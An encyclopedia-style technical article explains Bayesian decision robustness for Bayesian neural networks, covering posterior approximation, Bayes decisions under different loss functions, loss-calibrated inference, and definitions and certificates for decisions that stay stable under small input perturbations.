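# Bayesian decision robustness: whether the prediction with the lowest posterior expected loss holds for every input in a neighbourhood

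## How a Bayesian model chooses a prediction

A statistical prediction model has Bayesian decision robustness if the prediction it outputs stays acceptable when its input changes slightly. Researchers study this property mostly for neural networks whose weights have a probability distribution, in uses such as traffic-sign recognition and aircraft collision avoidance, where a small change to an image or sensor reading should not turn a correct output into a wrong one. A Bayesian model averages over many possible functions to get a probability distribution over outcomes. It then chooses the prediction with the lowest expected loss under that distribution, using a loss function that assigns a number to each kind of error.

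### From prior to posterior predictive distribution

Bayesian learning, like ordinary training, starts with a training set D of inputs x₁, x₂, … and observed outcomes y₁, y₂, …, and a family of functions that differ only in their parameters w. For a straight line, w consists of a slope and an intercept; for a neural network, it consists of all the weights. Each w gives a probability p(y | x, w) for the outcome y at the input x. Ordinary training looks for a single w that fits the data well, whereas Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every w and updates those probabilities using the data.

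The prior, p(w), is the distribution over parameters before the data come in. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the observed outcomes if w is the right parameter; for independent observations it is the product of the terms p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w). Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood and rescales the result so that the total probability is one:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

This is the posterior. To forecast the outcome at a new input x, one averages the forecasts of all the parameters, counting each in proportion to its posterior probability:

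p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The result is the posterior predictive distribution.

Suppose there are three candidate functions, A, B and C, with equal prior probability, and the observed data have probability 0.02 under A and 0.01 under each of the others. The posterior probabilities are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.9 under A, 0.4 under B and 0.2 under C, the posterior predictive probability of rain is 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.60. Using only A, the best-fitting function, would give a forecast of 0.9. A user who cancels an event when the chance of rain exceeds 0.75 would cancel with the forecast of 0.9 but not with the forecast of 0.60.

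### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. The usual prior is an independent Gaussian for each weight. In classification, the last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into class probabilities. In regression, the network's output usually serves as the mean of a Gaussian. Bayes' rule still applies, but nobody can evaluate it exactly because the constant p(D) is an integral over as many dimensions as there are weights, and the network is a non-linear function of all of them. For example, *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cobb, Roberts and Gal, 2018) used a road-scene network with 5,467,500 parameters. Practitioners therefore approximate the posterior, and two methods for doing so recur throughout the robustness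 literature.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weight vector as the position of a frictionless particle on a surface whose height is the negative logarithm of the posterior density. In each round, HMC gives the particle a random push, follows its path for some steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for numerical error. The positions form a chain whose long-run distribution is the posterior. The output is a finite list of weight vectors, each of which defines a complete network. HMC assumes nothing about the posterior's shape and is correct in the limit of infinitely many rounds, but it is slow and successive samples resemble each other. Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, call HMC the gold standard for BNNs, but for large networks they use variants that need less computation because they estimate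 the gradient from part of the data.

Variational inference (VI) replaces the posterior p with a simple distribution q(w), usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts its means and variances to bring it close to the posterior. VI measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(q ‖ p), the average under q of log(q/p), which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The posterior's normalising constant is unknown, but it does not depend on q, so a computer can instead minimise the average of −log p(D | w) under q, plus KL(q ‖ prior). *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes this quantity as the ordinary training loss, averaged over the random weights, plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. VI is fast, and a user can draw any number of networks from q afterwards. However, independent Gaussians cannot represent correlations between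 weights or a posterior with several peaks.

### The Bayes decision under different losses

Let L(a, y) be the loss from predicting a when the outcome is y. The posterior expected loss of a at input x, also called the posterior predictive risk, is the average of L(a, y) under the posterior predictive distribution:

ρ(a, x) = ∫ L(a, y) p(y | x, D) dy

The Bayes decision ŷ(x) is the prediction a that minimises the posterior expected loss ρ(a, x). Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) define the final output of a BNN this way in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*. The user chooses the loss, so the same predictive distribution can lead to different decisions.

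The simplest loss for classification is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for the right class and 1 for any wrong one. If class i has predictive probability pᵢ, choosing it has expected loss 1 − pᵢ, the probability that it is wrong. The Bayes decision is therefore the most probable class.

In a BNN, pᵢ is the posterior average of the networks' softmax probabilities. Averaging the logits first and then converting the result to a probability gives a different number, and sometimes a different class. Take two classes and three equally probable networks whose logits for class 1 (here the log-odds of class 1 against class 0) are 4, −1.5 and −1.5. The average logit is 0.33, which corresponds to a class-1 probability of 0.58. The three networks' class-1 probabilities are 0.98, 0.18 and 0.18, which average 0.45, so the Bayes decision is class 0. One very confident network can dominate an average of logits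 because a logit has no upper limit, but it can contribute at most 1/3 to an average of three probabilities. The Bayes decision can also differ from a majority vote. If the class-1 probabilities are 0.99, 0.45 and 0.45, two of the three networks predict class 0, but the average is 0.63, so the Bayes decision is class 1.

For numerical outcomes the usual choice is the squared loss, (a − y)². Lancaster University's *Week 5 Bayesian statistics* derives the Bayes decision by minimising the expected loss, a² − 2aE[Y] + E[Y²]. Setting the derivative, 2a − 2E[Y], to zero gives a = E[Y]. The Bayes decision is therefore the mean of the predictive distribution, and its expected loss is the variance of that distribution. For a BNN with Gaussian noise around the network's output, the predictive mean is the posterior average of the network's outputs.

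Under the absolute loss, |a − y|, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the median. Moving a prediction a small step δ to the right raises the loss by δ for every outcome to its left and lowers it by δ for every outcome to its right. The step therefore lowers the expected loss as long as more than half of the probability lies to the right, and the expected loss stops falling when the two sides balance. If a user instead rewards only an exact hit, or a near hit on a continuous scale, the best prediction is the mode, the peak of the distribution, as *Loss functions* (2017) notes.

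The mean and median of a predictive distribution can be far apart. If the outcome is 0 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2, the mean is 2 and the median is 0. Predicting the mean is better under squared loss, with an expected loss of 16 rather than 20, even though the outcome is never 2. Predicting the median is better under absolute loss, with an expected loss of 2 rather than 3.2. A small shift in the probabilities can also move the median much more than the mean. When the probability of the outcome 10 rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the mean moves from 4.9 to 5.1, but the median jumps from 0 to 10.

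### Unequal costs

In medical diagnosis, a missed disease and a false alarm are seldom equally harmful. Suppose that wrongly choosing class i incurs a loss Kᵢ, whatever the true class, and that a correct choice incurs no loss. Choosing i is wrong with probability 1 − pᵢ, so its expected loss is Kᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The Bayes decision is the class with the smallest expected loss, which is the most probable class when all the Kᵢ are equal.

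With two classes the rule becomes a threshold. Class 1 is the decision when K₁(1 − p₁) < K₀(1 − p₀), and since 1 − p₀ = p₁, this rearranges to

p₁ > K₁ / (K₀ + K₁)

*Bayesian reports*, a chapter of an online guide to Bayesian econometrics, gives the same threshold for a choice between two hypotheses. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a missed disease, the decision is "disease" when the probability of disease exceeds 0.1.

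In an appendix, Wicker and colleagues give the threshold Kᵢ/ΣK for any number of classes, where ΣK is the sum of all the costs. (They also give the two-class expected losses as K₀p₀ and K₁p₁; with Kᵢ as the cost of wrongly choosing i, these should be K₀p₁ and K₁p₀.) But deriving the threshold from the product rule relies on two probabilities determining each other, which they no longer do with three classes. If the costs are equal and the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the threshold is 1/3 and two classes pass it. With unequal costs, the only class that passes can be the wrong one. If the costs are 1, 1 and 10 and the probabilities are 0.07, 0.05 and 0.88, the thresholds are 0.083, 0.083 and 0.833, so only the third class passes. Its expected loss is 10 × 0.12 = 1.2, while the first class has an expected loss of 0.93 and is the Bayes decision.

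Class i is guaranteed to be the Bayes decision whenever pᵢ > Kᵢ/(Kᵢ + Kₘ), where Kₘ is the smallest K among the rival classes. This follows because pⱼ is at most 1 − pᵢ for any rival class j, so the rival's expected loss is at least Kⱼpᵢ. In the example, the threshold for the third class is 10/11, or about 0.91, and the third class, which is not the Bayes decision, falls below it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When all the K values are equal, the most probable class is the Bayes decision, but it meets the condition only if its probability is above one half, which is often not the case when there are many classes.

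Often the cost depends on the true class as well as on the choice. Cobb and colleagues set out such costs for an invented diabetes clinic:

| Diagnosis | Truly healthy | Truly mild | Truly severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | £0 | £50 | £100 |
| Mild | £40 | £0 | £35 |
| Severe | £45 | £30 | £0 |

The expected loss of a diagnosis is the average of the losses in its row of the table, weighted by the predictive probabilities. For a patient with probabilities of 0.55 healthy, 0.30 mild and 0.15 severe, the expected losses of the three diagnoses are £30.00, £27.25 and £33.75. The Bayes decision is therefore "mild", although "healthy" is the most probable condition.

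### Estimating the expected loss from sampled networks

Everything above assumes that the predictive probabilities are known. For a BNN, neither HMC nor VI gives a formula for the average over networks, so practitioners estimate it by Monte Carlo. They sample N weight vectors w₁, …, w_N from the approximate posterior, run each network on x, and average the N probabilities. Monte Carlo can also estimate the expected loss directly. Gutmann (2025), in *Notes (Decision making)*, calls the average of the loss over n sampled states the empirical risk.

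Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the sample average p̂ misses the true average p by t or more. For N independent samples of a quantity between 0 and 1, this probability is at most 2exp(−2Nt²). Setting this bound to 0.05 and t to 0.02 gives N = ln 40 / (2 × 0.02²), so about 4,600 networks are enough to estimate one class probability within 0.02 at 95% confidence. Halving the error takes four times as many. Estimating ten class probabilities within 0.02 at the same time takes about 7,500. If the quantity is a loss that runs from 0 to B, the number of networks needed for a given absolute error grows by a factor of B². For a squared loss with no upper limit, the inequality gives no bound.

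Published experiments use far fewer networks. Vadera and colleagues averaged over 100 in their tests on synthetic data, and over 30 for the sampling-based methods in a road-scene comparison. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a class probability only to within 0.14 with 100 networks and 0.25 with 30. Those figures assume the worst case, in which some networks give the class a probability of 0 and others a probability of 1. If the networks mostly agree, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between their probabilities, about 100 independent networks bring the estimate within 0.02. HMC samples are correlated, so a long chain may carry only as much information as a much smaller independent sample.

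When the predictive probability is close to one half, sampling error alone can change the predicted class. Suppose that the true predictive probability of class 1 is 0.51 and that the predictions of individual networks vary around this value with a standard deviation of 0.3. An average over 100 networks then has a standard error of 0.03 and falls below one half in about 37% of runs, so two runs on the same input can return different classes. This hardly changes the expected loss, since *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (Plummer, 2026) gives the extra 0-1 loss of the wrong class as |2p − 1|, which is 0.02 here. But the error is serious when testing whether a change in the input flips the decision, because a flip caused by resampling looks exactly the same. One remedy is to store a fixed list of networks and define the deployed model as their average. This makes the decision exactly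 reproducible, but the list's average still differs from the posterior's by the sampling error.

### When the posterior is only approximate

Drawing more samples does not correct an error in the distribution they come from. Wicker and colleagues use p(w | D) for the posterior estimated by HMC or VI, so they analyse the Bayes decision under that estimate. This decision can differ from the one under the exact posterior.

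Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (2011), illustrate the problem with a nuclear power plant whose temperature is uncertain. The operator can shut it down, at a moderate loss, or keep it running and risk a meltdown if the temperature is above a critical value. The exact posterior for the temperature has a large peak at a safe level and a small second peak near the critical value. A Gaussian fitted by minimising KL(q ‖ p), as in VI, fits the large peak and misses the small one. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the posterior is broader but still understates the chance of overheating. Under either approximation, keeping the plant running has the lower expected loss, but under the exact posterior, shutting it down does. If a meltdown has a loss of 100 and a shutdown a loss of 5, shutting down is better when the probability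 of a meltdown exceeds 0.05, so the decision depends entirely on a tail that contributes little to the overall fit.

How much an error in the approximation matters depends on the loss. In regression with squared loss, the prediction depends only on the mean of the approximate posterior, so an error in the variance doesn't change it. The same holds for the two-class Gaussian process model that Lacoste-Julien and colleagues analyse (a Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions), as long as the two kinds of error cost the same. Their rule is to predict the positive class when m > σb, where m is the mean of the model's latent score at x, σ is its standard deviation including noise, and b is the point below which a standard Gaussian has probability c₊/(c₊ + c₋). Here c₊ is the cost of a false positive and c₋ the cost of a false negative. Equal costs give b = 0, so σ has no effect.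 If a false negative costs 19 times as much as a false positive, b is −1.64. A case with m = −2 and σ = 1.5 is then classified as positive, because −2 is above −2.47. An approximation that gets m right but understates σ as 1 moves the threshold to −1.64 and predicts the negative class, which risks the more costly error.

VI is prone to these errors. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reviews large evaluations in which BNNs trained with VI became overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. It attributes the overconfidence to the approximation, which makes the posterior too narrow, rather than to Bayesian inference itself.

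An approximation can also go wrong when the predictive distribution has separate peaks. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) restricted the inner weights of a two-layer network to a finite list of settings (200,000 in their first experiments), which let them write the predictive distribution exactly as a weighted sum of Gaussians. That distribution had several peaks in many of the cases they tried. They also constructed settings of the inner weights that fit the training data equally well but predict different outcomes at the same test input. Their networks were small and their data random, and they acknowledge that a continuous prior might fill the gaps between the peaks, but they argue that an approximation built on one good setting would still understate the uncertainty. In the earlier example with outcomes 0 and 10, an approximation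 that keeps only the larger peak predicts 0 under either loss. This matches the true median but is 2 below the true mean, which adds 4 to the expected squared loss.

Plummer asks how large an error must be to change the decision. For two classes under 0-1 loss, where one class has approximate probability q, the smallest KL divergence that moves the predictive distribution to the decision boundary is ½ ln(1/(4q(1 − q))). This is 0.51 for q = 0.9, 0.02 for q = 0.6 and 0.0002 for q = 0.51. A small KL divergence therefore protects a confident decision but gives very little protection to a narrow one.

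The closer of two approximations to a posterior can lead to a worse decision. Plummer takes a four-dimensional Gaussian posterior in which the first two parameters have a correlation of 0.70 and the last two a correlation of 0.35. One approximation keeps the first correlation and drops the second, and the other does the reverse. Their KL divergences from the posterior are 0.074 and 0.624, so the first fits much better. The task is to estimate, under squared loss, the mean square of a combination of the last two parameters. The worse-fitting approximation gives the correct answer of 1.35, while the better-fitting one gives 1.00, with an excess loss of 0.1225.

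### Loss-calibrated inference

Loss-calibrated inference takes the loss into account when fitting the approximate posterior q. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues define the ideal objective to minimise as the expected loss of the decision based on q minus that of the exact Bayes decision, both under the exact posterior. Computing this objective requires the exact posterior, so they derive a substitute. They turn the loss L into a positive utility U = M − L, where M is a constant larger than any loss, and use Jensen's inequality to get a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected utility. The gap between the bound and this logarithm is the KL divergence from q to a tilted posterior, proportional to p(w | D)U(w, h), where h is the current decision.

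The algorithm alternates between fitting q to the tilted posterior with h fixed and recomputing the best decision with q fixed. The tilt gives more probability to parameters under which the current decision has high utility, so a bad first decision can reinforce itself, and alternating steps of this kind guarantee only a local optimum. As M grows, the tilt weakens and the method approaches ordinary VI.

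Lacoste-Julien and colleagues found modest gains when they first tested the method on 100 synthetic classification problems with 15 training points each. They scored decisions from 0 (as good as the Bayes decision) to 1 (always the opposite). Their baseline was the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian fitted at the posterior's peak. With a decision threshold of 0.16 and test inputs from the training range, calibration lowered the score from 0.0099 to 0.0084. At a threshold of 0.05 it made almost no difference (0.1890 against 0.1891). Expectation propagation, which ignores the loss but approximates this kind of posterior much better, improved on the baseline far more than calibration did, scoring 0.0011 and 0.0033.

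The case for calibration is stronger for large neural networks, where a better posterior may take too much compute. Cobb and colleagues adapted the method to BNNs that use dropout, a form of VI that switches off random weights during both training and prediction. Their objective is the usual dropout loss plus, for each training example, the negative logarithm of the current decision's expected utility. In the simulated diabetes clinic, the calibrated network classed 90% of healthy patients as healthy, against 76% for the standard network and 15% for a network trained with heavier weights on the important classes. All three avoided classing sick patients as healthy. The calibrated network classed 97% of severe cases correctly, against 100% for the standard one.

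Their road-scene experiment separates the effect of calibration from that of the decision rule. The utility favoured pedestrians, cyclists and cars. When the standard network output the most probable class for each pixel, its average utility was 0.619. Choosing the class with the highest expected utility instead raised the average to 0.676 without retraining, and calibration then raised it to 0.685. Most of the gain therefore came from using the Bayes decision. Calibration mattered more for individual important classes. For pedestrians, the overlap between predicted and true pixels rose from 0.06 to 0.13, which is still poor.

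*Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami, 2019) later extended the method from a finite set of choices to numerical decisions. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) introduced the calibrated version of expectation propagation that the 2011 results had indicated was needed. Others have applied the idea to Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of sampling methods that includes HMC, according to the short survey in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024).

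Vadera and colleagues object to calibrating the posterior to the loss. A posterior is supposed to reflect what the data show, and they find it unappealing that it should change when a user's preferences do. The posterior must also be refitted for every new loss, and every inference algorithm needs its own calibrated version. They instead leave the posterior alone and train a second network to correct the predictive distribution, balancing higher utility against KL divergence from the original. On a small synthetic problem, the average decision loss under VI fell from 0.019 to 0.016, a difference well within the spread of about 0.01 between repetitions. The gains were clearer on image data with moderately corrupted labels, but every method failed at the heaviest corruption. A corrected prediction takes one pass through a single network, with no averaging over samples. However, the output is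 no longer a posterior average, so a guarantee about the original BNN's decision does not carry over to the corrected one.

*Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) applies a related idea to training models that forecast by generating samples. It adds the loss that the forecast's own Bayes decision incurs at the observed outcome to the energy score, a standard measure of forecast quality. The method keeps both terms because many bad forecasts lead to the same good decision, which would make the decision loss alone a poor training target. Like the calibrated posteriors, it improves decisions on average over the data, and no term in its objective relates the decision at one input to the decision at a slightly different one.

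## What it means for the prediction to be stable around an input

A neural network can classify an image correctly and then misclassify it after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. An attacker can make such a change deliberately, but sensor noise or dirt on a lens can also alter an input. A guarantee against the worst small change also covers accidental changes of the same size.

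Wicker (2021) points out in *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* that the loss and the posterior do not depend on the test input. A change to the input therefore affects a Bayesian model's decision only through p(y | x, w), the forecast of each individual network. When these forecasts change, so does their average, and the Bayes decision changes if a different prediction now has the lowest expected loss.

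### The input set and the safe set

The input set T contains the test input x* and every perturbed version of it that the guarantee should cover. The most common choice is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x* by at most ε. In a traffic-sign experiment, Wicker and colleagues used ε = 2/255, so each of the 2,352 numbers in a colour image could change by up to two of its 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean distance instead, which allows a larger change to one pixel if the others change very little. The radius can also differ between coordinates. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, Wicker and colleagues set four different widths to match the spacing of the labelled data.

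The user has to choose T so that every input in it has the same correct output. If ε is too large, T includes inputs with different correct outputs, and a model that makes the same prediction throughout T must be wrong on some of them.

Wicker and colleagues take T to be a box, with a separate range for each coordinate. If T has another shape, one can enclose it in a box and analyse the box. A proof that the prediction is stable over the box also covers T. If the proof fails, the prediction may still be stable over T, because the input that makes the proof fail may lie in the part of the box outside T.

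The safe set S contains the acceptable outputs. In regression, it is usually an interval around the true value. In classification, it usually contains only the true class, but it can contain several classes. Wicker tested whether an aircraft network ever issues a dangerous climb or descend command in certain situations, so S in that test contains all the other commands.

Wicker and colleagues describe S by linear inequalities C y + d ≥ 0, for a matrix C and a vector d. In regression, with a true value t and a tolerance δ, the inequalities are y ≥ t − δ and y ≤ t + δ. In classification, they apply to the vector of predictive probabilities and require p_true − pⱼ ≥ 0 for every other class j. One can therefore think of S as either the true label or the set of probability vectors in which that label has the highest probability.

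### Three definitions of a stable decision

Wicker and colleagues call the Bayesian decision robust if

ŷ(x) ∈ S for every x in T.

The property holds if the Bayes decision for every input in T lies in S. Although the model is probabilistic, the property either holds or fails, because averaging over the posterior makes ŷ(x) a deterministic function of x. The predictive probabilities vary continuously with the input, so if the true class has strictly the highest predictive probability at x*, it also has the highest throughout some ball around x*. The size of that ball is what matters in practice.

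Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, compare each decision with the decision at the original input. Their condition is

‖ŷ(x) − ŷ(x*)‖ ≤ γ for every x in T,

where γ is the largest change that the user accepts. The two definitions coincide when S is the ball of radius γ around ŷ(x*). They come apart when S is centred on the truth and the model is slightly wrong at x*. Suppose that the true value is 50, the tolerance is 3 and the model predicts 52 at x*. With γ = 3, Adams and colleagues' definition accepts predictions from 49 to 55, while S runs from 47 to 53. A prediction of 54 then passes their test but is outside S, and a prediction of 48 is inside S but fails their test. To guarantee that predictions stay in S, the error at x* plus γ must be no more than the tolerance, so γ can be at most 1 here.

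For class labels, any γ below 1 requires the same class throughout T, because two different classes are at least 1 apart whether the labels are integers or one-hot vectors. This agrees with Wicker and colleagues' definition if the model classifies x* correctly. If the model gives the same wrong class everywhere in T, the decision is robust by Adams and colleagues' definition, but it is not in a safe set that contains only the true class.

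Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, state the condition for classifiers directly in terms of softmax probabilities. Let sᵢ(x, w) be the probability that the network with weights w gives to the true class i. For every other class j and every x in T, they require

E[sᵢ(x, w) − sⱼ(x, w)] ≥ 0,

where E is the average over the posterior. (The published formula has ≤ 0, which would require the true class to lose.) The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so the condition is simply pᵢ(x) ≥ pⱼ(x). Under 0-1 loss, this is Wicker and colleagues' definition with the true class as the only safe output, except that in an exact tie the condition holds even if the model breaks the tie in favour of j.

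Berrada and colleagues stress that the average must be over softmax probabilities, not logits. For the earlier logits of 4, −1.5 and −1.5, the average logit favours class 1, but the Bayes decision is class 0. A proof about average logits could therefore certify a class that the model does not output.

### Checking a classifier from its probability ranges

Wicker and colleagues give a simple sufficient test that uses the lowest and highest predictive probability of each class anywhere in T. If the true class's lowest probability exceeds every other class's highest, the decision is robust, because the true class then has the highest probability at every input in T. Guaranteed bounds on these extremes are enough for a certificate, and researchers can compute them by dividing up the space of weights. For one image of a 50 km/h sign, they showed that the correct class has a probability of at least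 0.81 throughout the ball. There were only two classes, so the other class's probability never exceeds 0.19.

With two classes, the test is exact apart from ties, since one class's highest probability is 1 minus the other's lowest. With three or more, a robust decision can fail it. Suppose that T has two inputs, with these predictive probabilities:

| | True class | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
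| Input 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Input 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The true class has the highest probability at both inputs, but its lowest probability, 0.40, is below the 0.45 that class 2 reaches at input 2. The decision therefore fails the test, which compares probabilities from different inputs. Berrada and colleagues' condition instead subtracts the other classes' probabilities from the true class's at each input, then takes the smallest difference. Here that difference is 0.05, which is positive, so the decision passes.

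For regression with a single output under squared loss, Adams and colleagues' definition holds exactly when the lowest and highest predictive means over T are both within γ of the mean at x*. With several outputs, using a separate range for each can again be too pessimistic. For example, if each of two outputs can move by 1, but never both at once, the separate ranges give a maximum Euclidean distance of 1.41, while the true maximum is 1.

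### Individual networks and their average

Wicker and colleagues also define probabilistic robustness, which concerns the individual networks in the posterior:

P_safe(T, S) = Prob(f^w(x) ∈ S for every x in T),

where f^w is the network with weights w, and w is a random draw from the posterior. It is the share of the posterior made up of networks that are safe throughout T, so it can take any value from 0 to 1. In decision robustness, one averages the networks at each input and then checks every input. In probabilistic robustness, one checks each network at every input and then measures how much of the posterior passed.

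Wicker illustrates the difference with a posterior over five functions. In a classification example, three functions with a total probability of 0.66 classify the whole ball correctly. In a regression example, two functions with a total probability of 0.45 stay within the tolerance. The Bayes decision is robust in both cases because the other functions' errors are too small to move the average out of the safe set.

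Probabilistic robustness can even be 0 when the decision is robust. Suppose that T has three points, and that three equally probable networks give the true class these probabilities in a two-class problem:

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Network B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Network C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Every network is wrong somewhere in the neighbourhood, so P_safe = 0. But at each point two confident, correct networks outweigh the one that is wrong, so the Bayes decision is correct throughout the neighbourhood.

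Probabilistic robustness can also be high when the decision is wrong, because it counts a network that is barely right the same as one that is certain. Suppose that networks with 90% of the posterior probability give the true class 0.51 throughout T, and the rest give it 0. Then P_safe = 0.9, but the average probability of the true class is 0.9 × 0.51 ≈ 0.46, so with two classes the decision is wrong at every point in T.

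A stricter safe set can avoid this problem. If a share q of the posterior gives the true class a probability of at least m throughout T, the posterior average of that probability is at least qm throughout T, and the decision is robust whenever qm exceeds one half. To meet this condition, q must exceed about 0.98 when m = 0.51, but only about 0.56 when m = 0.9.

A probabilistic robustness of 1 guarantees a robust decision under squared loss or 0-1 loss as long as S is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. An interval is convex, and so is the set of probability vectors in which one particular class has the highest probability, but the set in which any of several classes can have the highest probability is not. Suppose an aircraft network chooses between two safe commands and a dangerous one. The posterior puts half its weight on networks that give these commands probabilities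 of 0.6, 0 and 0.4, and half on networks that give them 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Every network chooses a safe command, so P_safe = 1. But the average probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the Bayes decision under 0-1 loss is the dangerous command.

P_safe matters when a system draws one network at random and uses it throughout T, because it is the probability that this network is safe. If the system averages over networks, the user needs decision robustness. Adams and colleagues object that probabilistic robustness is not directly related to attacks on the decision, and Wicker acknowledges that one cannot tell from a probabilistic robustness of 0.513 whether an adversarial example exists. Wicker recommends using probabilistic robustness to compare posteriors and to measure uncertainty. If S contains all outputs within δ of the mean prediction at x*, then 1 − P_safe is the probability that a sampled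 network's output differs from that mean by more than δ somewhere in T.

### How the loss affects stability

The same predictive probabilities can give a stable decision under one loss and an unstable one under another. Suppose that T contains two versions of a patient's record, for which the model gives illness probabilities of 0.05 and 0.30. Under 0-1 loss, the decision is "well" for both. If a missed illness costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for "ill" is 1/11, or about 0.09. With a false alarm costing 1, the expected losses are:

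| Illness probability | Loss of "well" | Loss of "ill" | Bayes decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | well |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.70 | ill |

Unequal losses can also make a decision more stable. If the two probabilities were 0.40 and 0.60, the decision would change under 0-1 loss but would be "ill" both times under the unequal losses. The decision changes within T when the threshold falls between the lowest and highest probabilities there. A certified probability range is therefore more useful than a certificate for a single loss function. If the range is 0.05 to 0.30, the decision is "well" throughout when the loss for a missed illness is less than about 2.3 times the loss for a false alarm, and "ill" throughout when it is more than 19 times as large.

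With more classes and a full table of costs, one has to compare expected losses. Let L(i, k) be the loss from choosing class i when the truth is k. Class i is a Bayes decision at x if, for every other choice j,

Σₖ [L(j, k) − L(i, k)] pₖ(x) ≥ 0.

These inequalities are linear in the probabilities, so the safe set remains convex and Berrada and colleagues' approach of comparing classes at the same input still works.

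In regression, too, whether the prediction is stable can depend on the loss. In the earlier example with outcomes 0 and 10, raising the probability of 10 from 0.49 to 0.51 moved the mean by 0.2 and the median by 10. If two inputs in T have these probabilities and the largest acceptable change is 1, the prediction is stable across these two inputs under squared loss but not under absolute loss.

### What a stable decision leaves out

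A model that always makes the same prediction is perfectly stable but may be useless. If a classifier classifies every patient as healthy, its decision never changes, however large T is. If 95% of patients are healthy, the decision is also correct throughout T for 95% of them, provided that all inputs in T have the same true class. The share of certified inputs is high even though the classifier misses every illness, so a user also needs to know the share for each class.

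The expected loss can rise while the decision stays the same. Under 0-1 loss, both records in the illness example lead to the prediction "well", but the expected loss is 0.05 for one and 0.30 for the other. In regression with squared loss, the predictive variance, and therefore the expected loss, can change while the mean stays the same. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports that most tests of Bayesian models use attacks aimed at the predictive mean, and introduces attacks that also change the uncertainty. Such an attack could defeat a system that passes uncertain cases to a person, even if the prediction hardly changed.

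A user can also limit the expected loss by requiring ρ(ŷ(x), x) ≤ r for every x in T. Under 0-1 loss, the top class must then have a probability of at least 1 − r throughout T. The 50 km/h sign meets this requirement for r = 0.2 because its probability is at least 0.81 throughout T.

Another option is to keep the whole predictive distribution stable. If no class probability changes by more than τ within T, and the most probable class at x* leads by more than 2τ, that class remains the most probable throughout T. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) develops defences for predictive distributions, treating the attacker's changes as random, and describes robust decision-making as a crucial next step.

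Conversely, a decision near a tie can flip with almost no increase in expected loss, as Plummer's formula for the extra 0-1 loss showed. But if the old class was correct, the small change in the model's probabilities has turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Decision robustness also allows the prediction to vary between inputs in T, provided that every prediction is in S. Someone who must make one choice for the whole neighbourhood can pick the one with the best worst-case utility, as Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026) do in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*.

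### Certifying that a model stays unsure

If an input belongs to none of the model's classes, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier, the model should not give any class a high probability. Wicker and colleagues express this by letting S contain the probability vectors in which no class exceeds a limit τ. A certificate then proves that no change within T can raise any class's probability above τ.

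This is also a form of decision robustness if the model can decline to answer. Suppose a wrong class has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c. The most probable class has an expected loss of 1 minus its probability, so the Bayes decision is to decline when the highest probability is below 1 − c. Setting τ just below 1 − c makes the two properties essentially the same. A limit of τ = 0.4 corresponds to c ≈ 0.6.

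Wicker and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on 1,000 images of clothing. Its confidence on the unaltered images never exceeded about 0.25. With τ = 0.4, the average bounds ruled out a confident classification up to ε = 0.06, but the bounds gave no guarantee at ε = 0.10. For the two-class traffic-sign network, they used τ = 0.55 and ε = 2/255, and certified uncertainty for 398 of 400 images of random noise, eight of ten nonsense signs and nine of ten foreign signs.

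The last two samples are very small, and the network was only 72% accurate on ordinary test images. A model that gave both classes a probability of 0.5 on every image would pass all of these tests. The traffic-sign network was more informative than that, since Wicker and colleagues also certified correct answers for 53.8% of the 250 ordinary images they checked.

The posterior average can be near 0.5 because every network is unsure, or because half of them are certain of one class and half of the other. The networks disagree only in the second case. To detect disagreement, Wicker and colleagues suggest checking that P_safe is low for every class, which proves that the networks do not all choose the same class throughout T. However, P_safe can also be low because individual networks change their answers within T. In the three-network example, every network did so and P_safe was 0 for both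 classes, although any two networks agreed at one of the three points.

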